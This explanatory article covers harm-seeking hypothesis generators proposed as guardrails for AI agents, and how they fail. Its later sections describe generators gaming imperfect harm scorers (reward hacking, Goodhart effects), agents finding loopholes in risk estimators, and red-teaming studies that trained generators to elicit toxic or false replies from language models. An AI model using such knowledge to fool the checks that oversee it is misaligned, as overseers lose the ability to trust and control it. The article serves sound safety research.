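# How harm-seeking hypothesis generators go wrong: exploited harm scorers, implausible stories and unstable training

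## What is a harm-seeking hypothesis generator, and why build one?

A harm-seeking hypothesis generator is a model trained to produce hypotheses about how the world works under which a given action would cause serious harm. Researchers have suggested using it as one part of a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. AI agents are systems that run code, send messages, operate equipment or do anything else with consequences outside a conversation. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would search for a plausible hypothesis under which the action would cause serious harm, and would block the action if it found one.

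The idea comes largely from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and his collaborators. It responds to the limits of the usual pre-release tests, which Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes as spot checks. Passing these tests proves much less than failing them, because conditions after release may differ from the test, an attacker may think of something the testers did not, and an AI system may recognise the test and behave well while it lasts. A guardrail that runs at the moment of action only has to judge one action in one context.

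It still has to judge under uncertainty. Several explanations usually fit the same past data but lead to different predictions. Ordinary training methods tend to settle on one and drop others that fit equally well, because the training objective doesn't require keeping them. The resulting system can be confidently wrong about something very important.

### A committee with one correct member

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain their answer by imagining a committee of wise humans. The members' theories all fit the available data equally well, but exactly one is correct, and nobody knows which. Each member states a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

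Averaging the forecasts gives each member equal weight, which works as long as the correct member's forecast is close to the majority's. Suppose nine out of ten members assign a probability of harm of 0.001 and the tenth assigns 0.9. The average is about 0.09, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 0.1 would allow the action. If the tenth member is correct, the action will very probably do harm.

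A more careful rule takes the highest forecast on the committee. Because the committee includes a correct member, the highest forecast is an upper bound on the true risk, even if we don't know which member is correct.

Under this rule, a large enough committee will never approve any action, because it will contain somebody who foresees disaster in everything. The committee in the example avoids this only because the example assumes that its members are equally credible. Real hypotheses vary in credibility, so a usable rule has to weigh the harm a hypothesis predicts against how plausible it is.

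### Weighing plausibility against harm

A hypothesis here, often called a "theory" in the papers, is a possible account of how the world works that fits the evidence to some degree and predicts what an action would cause. Harm is a yes-or-no event. Hypotheses can differ about what counts as harm as well as about the facts, so the proposal handles a safety rule written in ambiguous ordinary language by making each reading of the rule part of some hypothesis.

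Bayesian probability supplies the measure of believability. The prior is the probability a hypothesis gets before any evidence comes in. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay of early 2024, suggests a prior that favours short hypotheses and halves with every extra bit needed to write one down. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence people actually observed. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that all the hypotheses together sum to one, yields the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. With h for a hypothesis and D for the data:

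P(h | D) is proportional to P(h) × P(D | h)

If two hypotheses have equal prior probabilities, and one gives the observed data a probability of 0.2 while the other gives it 0.1, their posterior probabilities are two thirds and one third. Below, "plausibility" means posterior probability.

The central criterion appears in the paper as Proposition 3.3. Among all hypotheses, take the one that maximises

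P(h | D) × P(harm | h, action)

which is its posterior times the probability of harm if it is true. Call the winner the cautious hypothesis. The guardrail then treats the cautious hypothesis's own probability of harm as an upper bound on the real one. The proposition states that, once enough data has come in, this is correct: the true probability of harm is no greater than the one the cautious hypothesis predicts.

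The bound holds because the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches one as data accumulates, and eventually exceeds the posterior of every rival. After that, a rival can win on the product only by predicting more harm than the true hypothesis, since its posterior is smaller. If no rival wins, the winner is the true hypothesis, which also satisfies the bound.

The guarantee in Proposition 3.3 depends on several conditions. The true hypothesis must be among the candidates and have a prior above zero, since no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The candidates must make distinguishable predictions, and it must be possible in principle to list them one by one. The observations must be independent draws from one unchanging source. Bengio and colleagues concede that this last assumption is unrealistic, and they prove a separate result for shifting data that relies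 on a plausibility cut-off. Proposition 3.3 also doesn't specify how much data is enough, so nobody can use it to tell whether a particular dataset is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

### The infusion pumps

This example, with made-up figures, shows how the criterion behaves. A hospital's AI agent proposes to install a software update on the infusion pumps, which meter drugs into patients' veins at the bedside. Harm means that at least one patient gets a dangerous dose. Five hypotheses are still under consideration.

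| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update works as tested | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| The update works, but its test logs contain alarming words | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Dosing-unit error | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.048 |
| Tampered update | 0.0199 | 0.9 | 0.0179 |
| Chain of coincidences | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

In a dosing-unit error, new software might read milligrams where the pump's drug library uses micrograms. Under the tampering hypothesis, somebody altered the file before it reached the hospital. In the chain of coincidences, unrelated mishaps happen to combine and make harm certain.

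Adding up the last column gives the total probability of harm, about 0.067. This is the committee's average again, now weighted by plausibility. It is low because 90 per cent of the posterior probability belongs to hypotheses under which almost nothing goes wrong. The dosing-unit error has the largest product, 0.048, so the product criterion selects it. The guardrail then uses that hypothesis's own probability of harm, 0.6. With a limit of 0.1, the cautious rule would block the update, which averaging would allow.

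Both factors are needed. If the generator maximised only the posterior, it would select "works as tested" and the guardrail would approve the update. Maximising only harm would select the chain of coincidences, and the guardrail would then block everything, because someone can invent such a chain for any action.

Given everything known, 0.067 is the correct probability of harm, and a hospital that could quantify how bad a delay would be, as well as an injury, might sensibly act on it. The figure of 0.6 is deliberately pessimistic, because it is the risk if the most worrying of the credible accounts is true. Using it leads to overcaution, which Bengio and colleagues list first among their open problems. They warn that some simple hypotheses may still fit even a very large dataset while wrongly predicting that harmless actions cause harm.

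The pump example also shows why it matters that the guarantee holds only in the limit. If somebody did tamper with the update, the true probability of harm is 0.9, so 0.6 is not an upper bound. More data would eventually fix this by raising the posterior of tampering until that hypothesis had the highest product of posterior and harm probability, but the hospital has to decide with the data it has.

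The rule has had only one direct experimental test, and a very small one. Bengio and colleagues built a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known string of ten zeros and ones, and its average payout depends on how that string matches a hidden one of the same length. The agent learns about the hidden string by playing. If a payout exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so seeking reward directly conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that averaged across hypotheses prevented every explosion when its limit was strict and allowed frequent explosions when the limit was loose. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the strictest settings of the paper's other guardrail, which rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little reward. The test broke two of the proposition's assumptions,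 because the agent's changing behaviour changes the data it collects and different hidden strings can imply identical payouts. The experiment therefore illustrates the guardrail's caution and overcaution better than it confirms the theorem.

### Why the search needs a trained model

That experiment needed no search, because a hidden string of ten zeros and ones has only 1,024 possible values and a program can score all of them. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the count, and a hundred such facts give roughly 10^30 combinations. Bengio wants hypotheses as general as computer programs of any length. There are infinitely many of these, so nobody can list them all, and the guardrail needs its answer before every action.

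Even a single hypothesis would be far too large to write out or score if it had to cover everything relevant to a hospital. Bengio and colleagues therefore hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, but they leave deriving such bounds as an open problem. A partial story states some facts about what could happen and leaves the rest open. Every row of the table is a partial story. For example, "dosing-unit error" specifies one fact about the update and nothing about staffing, the patients or the other equipment on the ward.

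The proposed search method is amortized inference. Engineers train a neural network on many cases in advance, so that it can quickly give an approximate answer for each action without a fresh search. The method is called amortized because the heavy computation is done once and reused for all later queries. The network can also apply patterns from one case to another. For example, if unit errors turned up in the software of one medical device, the network may propose them for a different device that wasn't in its training data. Older sampling methods, which explore the possibilities through small random changes, could in principle do the same job, but Bengio expects learned networks to be much more efficient because they can generalize in this way.

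Amortization adds a second limit, which is easy to confuse with the one in Proposition 3.3. As computation grows, the network's estimate approaches the exact posterior, whereas Proposition 3.3 describes how the exact posterior approaches the truth as data grows. Bengio's claim that his approach needs asymptotic compute rather than asymptotic data refers to the estimate. The guarantee that the cautious hypothesis bounds the real risk also needs asymptotic data.

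A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is one kind of network suited to this work. It is trained to sample objects with probability proportional to a given reward, so an object with twice the reward should come up twice as often. It builds each object in steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn as much reward as it can, may find one high-scoring object and repeat it. If the reward is posterior times probability of harm, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would propose the dosing-unit error in about 72 per cent of its samples for the pumps and the tampered update in about 27 per cent, leaving roughly 1.5 per cent for the other three rows together. A pure maximiser would propose the dosing-unit error every time and never the more dangerous tampered update.

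If the hospital installed the update and a patient came to harm, those percentages would be the probabilities of the different explanations. Bengio proposed sampling from this distribution in 2024: the probability of a hypothesis given harm, the action, the context and the data. He compares it to how people sometimes think of a worst case just before acting. The scenario fits everything else they know and ends in catastrophe, so they hesitate or look for a safer route.

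His essay divides the task in two. First, a network learns to sample hypotheses conditional on harm, while its developers track the size of its errors. Second, some method has to determine whether any hypothesis exceeds a threshold. The best outcome would be a mathematical proof that none does, an approach he credits to his collaborator David Dalrymple. Failing that, he wants a search good enough that finding nothing "inspires confidence that none exist". The essay's threshold applies to the product, which is 0.048 for the dosing-unit error, whereas the guardrail in the later experiment applies its limit to the winning hypothesis's own probability of harm, which is 0.6, so anyone choosing a limit has to know which of the two numbers it applies to.

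Designers can also choose how strongly the generator favours high-reward hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low "temperature", which concentrates the samples on the highest-reward hypotheses. Squaring the reward does this. In the pump example, it brings the search closer to the maximisation in Proposition 3.3 by raising the dosing-unit error to about 88 per cent of samples, but it also cuts the tampered update to about 12 per cent. If the samples are concentrated too much, the generator will almost never propose some plausible hypotheses. Bengio regards a missed hypothesis of this kind as the really serious error. He worries much less about implausible hypotheses that slip in, because they only make the guardrail more cautious than necessary.

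### What exists in 2026

Most of this is still a plan. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without having goals of its own. LawZero's research page describes the design as a generator checked by a neutral estimator, and says LawZero expects the system to provide guardrails in the future.

The theory is the most advanced part of this work. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities. It works alongside an Explainer, which proposes statements for it to assess. The pipeline also needs a step that converts raw text into statements and marks each as either a claim somebody made or a fact about the world. The paper lists requirements for this step but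 does not give a completed algorithm. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and that the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

Patriquin (2026) reported in July, in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail that could attach to other companies' models, and that it had not decided what its eventual product would be. Canada and Germany are backing LawZero with C$300 million, which will pay for researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

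Nobody appears to have published results from a complete guardrail that contains a trained harm-seeking generator, so evidence about how one would fail has to come from theory, small experiments and partly similar systems.

### Where the reward can go wrong

The infusion-pump table contains correct probabilities, but a working guardrail would have only estimates from two learned models. A harm scorer would estimate how probable harm is if a given hypothesis is true, and a plausibility scorer would estimate the hypothesis's posterior. Together they make up the evaluator, and the generator's reward depends on their estimates even when those are wrong. Bengio and colleagues close their list of open problems with a related worry, that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Training a generator against that same estimator adds a second optimiser that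 could find them, this one introduced by the guardrail's own designers.

This arrangement can fail in three ways. In scorer exploitation, the generator raises the harm score without finding a hypothesis that predicts more harm. For example, a faulty harm scorer that reacts to alarming words might give the second row of the table 0.95 instead of 0.001, and the resulting product of 0.285 would be well above that of the dosing-unit error. A far-fetched story, such as the chain of coincidences, does predict harm but has a negligible posterior. It can still win if the plausibility scorer overrates it or if the reward gives plausibility too little weight. Training can also become unstable when developers keep retraining the evaluator on the generator's latest proposals, because every correction to one model changes what works best for the other, and the two may never settle.

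## How does rewarding harm teach a generator to exploit its scorer?

Any harm score is the sum of two quantities:

harm score = true probability of harm + error

The "true" probability is the one the hypothesis implies. The error is positive when the scorer overrates a hypothesis and negative when it underrates one. In the pump example, the faulty scorer gives the alarming-logs hypothesis 0.95 when the true probability is 0.001. The resulting reward of 0.285 is about six times that of the dosing-unit hypothesis. Training shifts the generator towards hypotheses with higher rewards, even if the generator has no intention to deceive, and a single reward number doesn't distinguish harm from scorer error. Bengio and colleagues allow for a faulty scorer, since they suggest that the specification of harm could come from a language model, "perhaps unreliably".

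The same thing happens, more mildly, with a scorer whose errors average out to zero. Suppose a hundred hypotheses all imply the same probability of harm. The one with the highest score is then the one with the largest upward error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They study best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a score, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. The larger n is, the more likely it is that the chosen output scored highest because of a large error.

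If true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected size of the effect is easy to calculate. The share of a high score's excess over the average that is real equals

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

When the two variances are equal, a score 0.4 above average corresponds to a true value only 0.2 above average. Harm scores can't follow this pattern exactly, because they are probabilities and can't exceed 1. The scorer can overrate a hypothesis with a true harm of 0.95 by at most 0.05, but it can overrate a harmless one by almost 1. The largest possible overestimates are therefore for hypotheses with little true harm.

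### Ten fakes and one real hazard

Rare errors can still dominate the high scores if real hazards are rarer. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that an untrained generator makes 10,000 proposals about some action. One in ten thousand describes a real hazard, and one in a thousand describes a fake hazard that the scorer rates as real. The scorer gives both kinds a score near 1 and everything else a score near 0. It therefore scores about 99.9 per cent of the proposals correctly, but its high scores go to about ten fakes and one real hazard. Generating more proposals doesn't improve the ratio, since 100,000 would yield about a hundred fakes and ten real hazards.

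Training can make the ratio much worse. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that score above the current average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which outputs gain probability under these methods. In the simplest case they analyse, the push on each output (strictly, on the number from which the model computes its probability) equals

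current probability × (its score − current average score)

If two outputs have the same score but one is ten times as common, training reinforces the more common one ten times as strongly. Suppose all the fakes in the example come from one trick and all the real hazards from one story. The equation then implies that by the time fakes make up half of the proposals, they outnumber the real hazard by about 270 to one, as training concentrates on the high-scoring output that was easiest to find.

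This analysis uses a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues also report experiments with language models that support the general picture. Scoring errors on outputs that the generator almost never produces have a negligible effect on a training run of limited length, so a harm scorer may have many flaws that never matter. But real hazards that the generator almost never proposes are just as hard to reinforce. Shang and colleagues also prove that a common output with a mediocre reward can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, even when the rewards contain no errors. In a guardrail, a familiar minor hazard could delay the search for a rare catastrophe in this way.

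### Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

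Regressional Goodhart is the general form of the winner's curse. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this. This variant is the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, recommends a Bayesian correction. Under the variance formula above, that means discounting every high score by the same fraction. This doesn't change the hypotheses' order, so a higher score still means more expected harm.

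Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. It occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people have seen the measure work. The measure may rest on a simplification that held only within the observed range, or the underlying relationship may change outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A harm scorer can fail in the same way, because a generator under training can produce hypotheses unlike any in the scorer's training data.

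In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between a measure and its goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without students learning more. An ordinary accident report contains alarming words because something alarming happened, but a generator can put those words into a hypothesis that implies no harm. A scorer that relies on them will then be wrong.

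A generator with no aims of its own is therefore exposed to all three of these mechanisms. Adversarial Goodhart is different because it requires a second agent with its own goals. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes for the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant model such incentives as adding the authority's measure to the agent's existing goals. A generator with no existing goals would pursue only the measure. That can still cause extremal and causal failures, but the generator has no reason to hide an exploit during testing or to steer the guardrail towards some other end. This changes if developers build the generator from a model that has already acquired goals. The agent whose actions the guardrail checks may have goals too, and it would gain from the opposite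 errors, which make harmful actions look safe.

Further optimisation can waste effort or do damage, depending partly on how common very large scoring errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors are rare enough, stronger optimisation keeps improving the true result. If the errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning extreme ones are relatively common, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than before training. The errors in the reward models they measured did not appear to be heavy-tailed.

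Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the usual assumption that errors are independent of true values. In their worst example, large errors tend to accompany small true values, and optimisation drives the true value to its minimum. Overestimates of harm depend on the true value in a similar way, because harmless hypotheses leave the most room for them. The theorem doesn't transfer directly, since its errors can grow without limit. On a scale that stops at 1, the outcome depends on how many of the hypotheses near the top are fakes, which is the ratio in the counting example.

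### The curve that rises and falls

The standard experiment on this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

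The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted this against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula predicts that the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

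Gao and colleagues attribute most of α's shortfall, compared with the slope of the proxy score, to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart. The fall in the gold score points to a second cause, because well-behaved noise alone would only have slowed the rise. Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. When the language model was five times larger, its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, so in this range a stronger optimiser didn't exploit the proxy more.

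The experiment studied preferred answers rather than harmful hypotheses. Its gold standard was a model, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the gold scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also didn't expect it to capture adversarial Goodhart, because its GPT-3-series models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They warn that the curves may not hold for more capable models, and anyone building a generator now would start from a far more capable one.

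### What later experiments changed

Later papers have found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reported the same rise and fall in ordinary best-of-n sampling.

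The true reward doesn't always fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, it changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It might keep rising if the scorer is good enough, but with a bad enough scorer even the first step of optimisation would lower it, so stopping early isn't always safe.

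Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for how the result depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. According to their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

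√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting errors. The dependence on M fitted the peak gold scores well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The logarithm makes progress expensive. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 and raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. If harm scorers follow a similar rule, collecting more labelled examples will extend the safe range of search slowly.

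The most relevant recent experiment uses a score that includes safety. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a control model for a simulated robot proposed several short sequences of movements. A checker simulated each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. The researchers deliberately put errors into the checker, such as noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects. They then compared different numbers of candidates from the same saved situations. Under a strict rule that allowed only movements the checker predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that selected an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, the faulty checker was more likely to rate at least one unsafe movement as safe.

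Across all 60 test cases and three kinds of checker error, increasing the search from 1 candidate to 75 under the ordinary scoring rule still helped a little on average, reducing the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. An accurate checker would have reduced it to 4.5 per cent, so the errors removed most of the possible benefit. The robot's search favours movements that look safe, but a harm-seeking generator favours hypotheses that look harmful, so the generator's exploits would first appear as false alarms. The danger would come from the real hazards that those false alarms displace.

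### One exploit or many

The training method affects how much an exploit displaces real hazards. With the faulty score in the pump example, a pure reward maximiser would propose the alarming-logs hypothesis every time. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would propose it in about 81 per cent of samples, the dosing-unit error in about 14 per cent and the tampered update in about 5 per cent. Twenty samples would have about a 95 per cent chance of including the dosing-unit error. If a later check rejected the alarming-logs hypothesis, the GFlowNet's samples would usually still contain a real hazard to examine, whereas the maximiser would have proposed no other hypotheses.

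This advantage is a main reason researchers developed GFlowNets. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* for problems such as drug discovery, where a learned score stands in for an expensive laboratory test. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning often settled on one or very few good molecules. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) argues that sampling in proportion to reward reduces the risk of missing something valuable when the reward captures the real objective only partly. *FlowRL* (2025) and *GFlowRL* (2026) apply the same principle to language models, to stop training from concentrating on one line of reasoning.

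In the robot experiment, Khattar and colleagues tested whether random selection helps when the score is faulty. Instead of always taking the top candidate, they drew from the candidates at random, with higher scores more likely. When the checker underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, the best amount of randomness reduced violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. With noisy positions the improvement was smaller, and too much randomness lost most of the benefit of having a checker.

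Proportional sampling can't fix errors in the score. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) notes that a GFlowNet trained on a proxy matches the distribution the proxy defines, so it depends on the proxy's quality. Even a perfect sampler would produce wrongly scored hypotheses in proportion to their reward. In the counting example, it would avoid the drift to 270 to one, because it gives equally scored hypotheses equal probability no matter how rarely the untrained generator proposed them. But if the 10,000 proposals were a fair sample of all hypotheses, it would still produce ten fakes for every real hazard.

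Exploits also tend to come in many versions. Suppose the pump's test logs contain a hundred alarming phrases, and each phrase produces its own partial story with a posterior of about 0.30 and a faulty harm score of 0.95. Partial stories can be true together, so their posteriors needn't add up to one, and each of the hundred can have a reward of 0.285. The dosing-unit error would then come up about once in 600 samples and the tampered update about once in 1,600. The output would look varied, but nearly all of it would repeat the same mistake. Sampling at a low temperature, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, makes the problem worse. With only one alarming-logs story, squaring the reward raises that story's share of samples from 81 to about 97 per cent.

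In drug discovery, diversity works well because a laboratory tests each batch of candidates and the researchers retrain the scorer on the results. A molecule that scored well only because of the scorer's error fails the test, but others in the batch may still pass. A guardrail must decide without such a test, because the only direct way to find out whether the update harms patients is to install it.

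## What happened when generators were trained against harm classifiers?

Automated red-teaming is the closest method to a harm-seeking hypothesis generator that researchers have tested. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before release. In the automated version, a generator writes a prompt, a target model replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. That estimate is the generator's reward.

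In red-teaming, anyone who doubts the classifier's score can read the target model's reply or run it through a second classifier. A hypothesis about the infusion pumps describes something that hasn't happened, so there is nothing comparable to inspect. Red-teaming experiments can therefore expose scorer exploitation that would go unnoticed in a guardrail. They may also understate the problem, because a red-teaming generator influences the reply only through the target model, whereas a hypothesis generator writes the text that the harm scorer reads.

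The three most informative studies date from 2023 and 2024. Their generators were versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, so their success rates are a poor guide to how today's systems would perform. The ways their classifiers failed are more relevant.

### Refusals that scored as toxic

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained a GFlowNet to write attack prompts. Yoshua Bengio is one of the co-authors, and the reward looks much like the one proposed for the guardrail:

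(toxicity score)^10 × probability of the prompt as ordinary text

The toxicity score is an average over five replies from the target. Raising it to the tenth power works like a very low temperature: a prompt that scores 0.9 gets about 350 times as much from this factor as one that scores 0.5. The other factor comes from a reference language model and penalises unnatural prompts. It takes the place of plausibility, although natural wording is no evidence that a statement is true.

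Balancing the two factors was difficult. Lee and colleagues show two grammatical prompts with nearly equal toxicity scores whose naturalness factors differ by more than 10^24. They expected more weight on toxicity to push the generator towards the classifier's mistakes, and more weight on naturalness to produce harmless prompts. They therefore added a second stage. They collected every first-stage prompt that passed a minimum on both measures (above 0.7 for toxicity) and trained a fresh copy of the generator to imitate them all equally.

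For targets with little safety training, the classifier was a RoBERTa model (a small language model from 2019) trained to detect hate speech. The researchers also used it with Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests, as the target, and then re-scored the results with Llama-Guard, a larger model built to judge whether conversations are safe. In all four examples they print, the target refused, yet the RoBERTa classifier gave toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama-Guard scored the same exchanges between 0.00 and 0.02.

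This looks like a real-system case of the alarming-words failure from the pump example. When the target declined a violent request, it repeated some of the request's language, which probably raised the RoBERTa classifier's score. The reward then magnified the error. If all five replies to a prompt scored the same as the worst of these examples, the toxicity factor would be about 0.66 under RoBERTa and about 10^-17 under Llama-Guard. RoBERTa scores this high also pass the 0.7 threshold, so the second stage would train the new generator to imitate such prompts as if they were real successes.

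Lee and colleagues report the same exploit with two reinforcement-learning methods as well as GFlowNets. The two were REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and PPO, a more elaborate one, used with a bonus for novelty. The exploit occurred with both against Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. Lee and colleagues don't report how often it occurred with any of the three methods.

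Switching the training to Llama-Guard removed the reward for refusals. The paper prints seven examples for each of the two targets. Each target complied in six of its seven, and Llama-Guard scored these exchanges between 0.71 and 0.97. The two refusals scored 0.08 and 0.02. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama-Guard supplied both the reward and the scores. One Llama-2 reply that scored 0.89 is a cheerful tutorial on selling an oddly described oil product at airports, and it is hard to see what harm it would do. Llama-Guard may simply have had fewer or less obvious errors for the generator to find.

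The better classifier also made the search harder, because real successes against these targets were rare. Against Gemma, Llama-Guard classified 98 per cent of REINFORCE's prompts as successes, but the prompts were almost identical. PPO with the novelty bonus had no successes. The GFlowNet's success rate was 12 per cent after its first stage and 85 per cent after its second. Against Llama-2, the PPO method never found a prompt good enough to use in the second stage, while the GFlowNet found 9,021. With a strict scorer, a weak search can therefore find no failures even when they exist.

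Lee and colleagues then tried the Gemma prompts on ten other models. REINFORCE's prompts succeeded 91 per cent of the time on one model and never on the other nine. The two-stage GFlowNet's prompts succeeded between 23 and 77 per cent of the time on all ten, so they probably didn't depend on a quirk of Gemma. This result doesn't rule out errors in Llama-Guard, which would affect the scores for every model.

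The reported exploits all involved targets that usually refuse. This fits the counting example, in which most high-scoring cases are fakes when real hazards are rare. Real hazards would normally be rare for a guardrail too, since most actions that a competent agent proposes are harmless.

### Fitting the classifier to the task

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers more systematically in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write prompts that would make a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that GPT-3's completion was false with a bonus for varied prompts. The researchers ran the experiment with three classifiers, each trained on different data.

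For the task-fitted classifier, they sampled 20,000 statements from GPT-3 itself and paid people to label each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The off-the-shelf classifier was trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false. A third classifier was trained on the same 20,000 statements with labels from ChatGPT, which agreed with the human labels 54 per cent of the time.

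| Labels behind the classifier | Accuracy on held-out false statements | Flagged as false before the attack | Flagged as false under attack | What the generator elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on GPT-3's statements | 44% | 30% | 74% | Political text resembling misinformation |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Abusive and violent text, neither true nor false |
| ChatGPT, on GPT-3's statements | 63% | 17% | 76% | Abusive text or code-like nonsense |

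All three generators succeeded according to the classifiers, and the one trained on CREAK did best. But Casper and colleagues read the completions and found that those from the CREAK and ChatGPT runs had no apparent tendency to be false. The scores did not show this, since the human-labelled classifier flagged 74 per cent of completions and the ChatGPT-labelled one flagged 76 per cent.

Ordinary accuracy tests would have been just as misleading. The classifier used to train the most successful generator recognised only 44 per cent of held-out false statements, the lowest figure of the three. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each classifier was tested on its own kind of label. Still, they suggest that accuracy on ordinary statements is a poor guide to how a classifier will score the unusual outputs a generator learns to produce. Each classifier was an ensemble of five models,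 but this didn't prevent the exploits.

Casper and colleagues attribute this success partly to the "neither" label. A classifier with only two labels has to label a violent fragment as either true or false, and the CREAK classifier labelled many as false. But the generator also exploited the ChatGPT-labelled classifier, which had three labels, so the extra label wasn't enough and the quality of the labelling probably mattered too. A harm scorer would have a similar problem with a hypothesis that makes no definite prediction.

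The failures in this experiment are better established than the success. Casper and colleagues describe the topics of the political completions and print examples, but they don't report how many of the completions people judged false. Many of the examples are garbled fragments that are hard to call true or false. Of the training statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans, one mentioned Democrats and one mentioned Barack Obama. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier generalised, learning that GPT-3's political claims were often false. But a classifier making errors far outside its training data could produce the same pattern.

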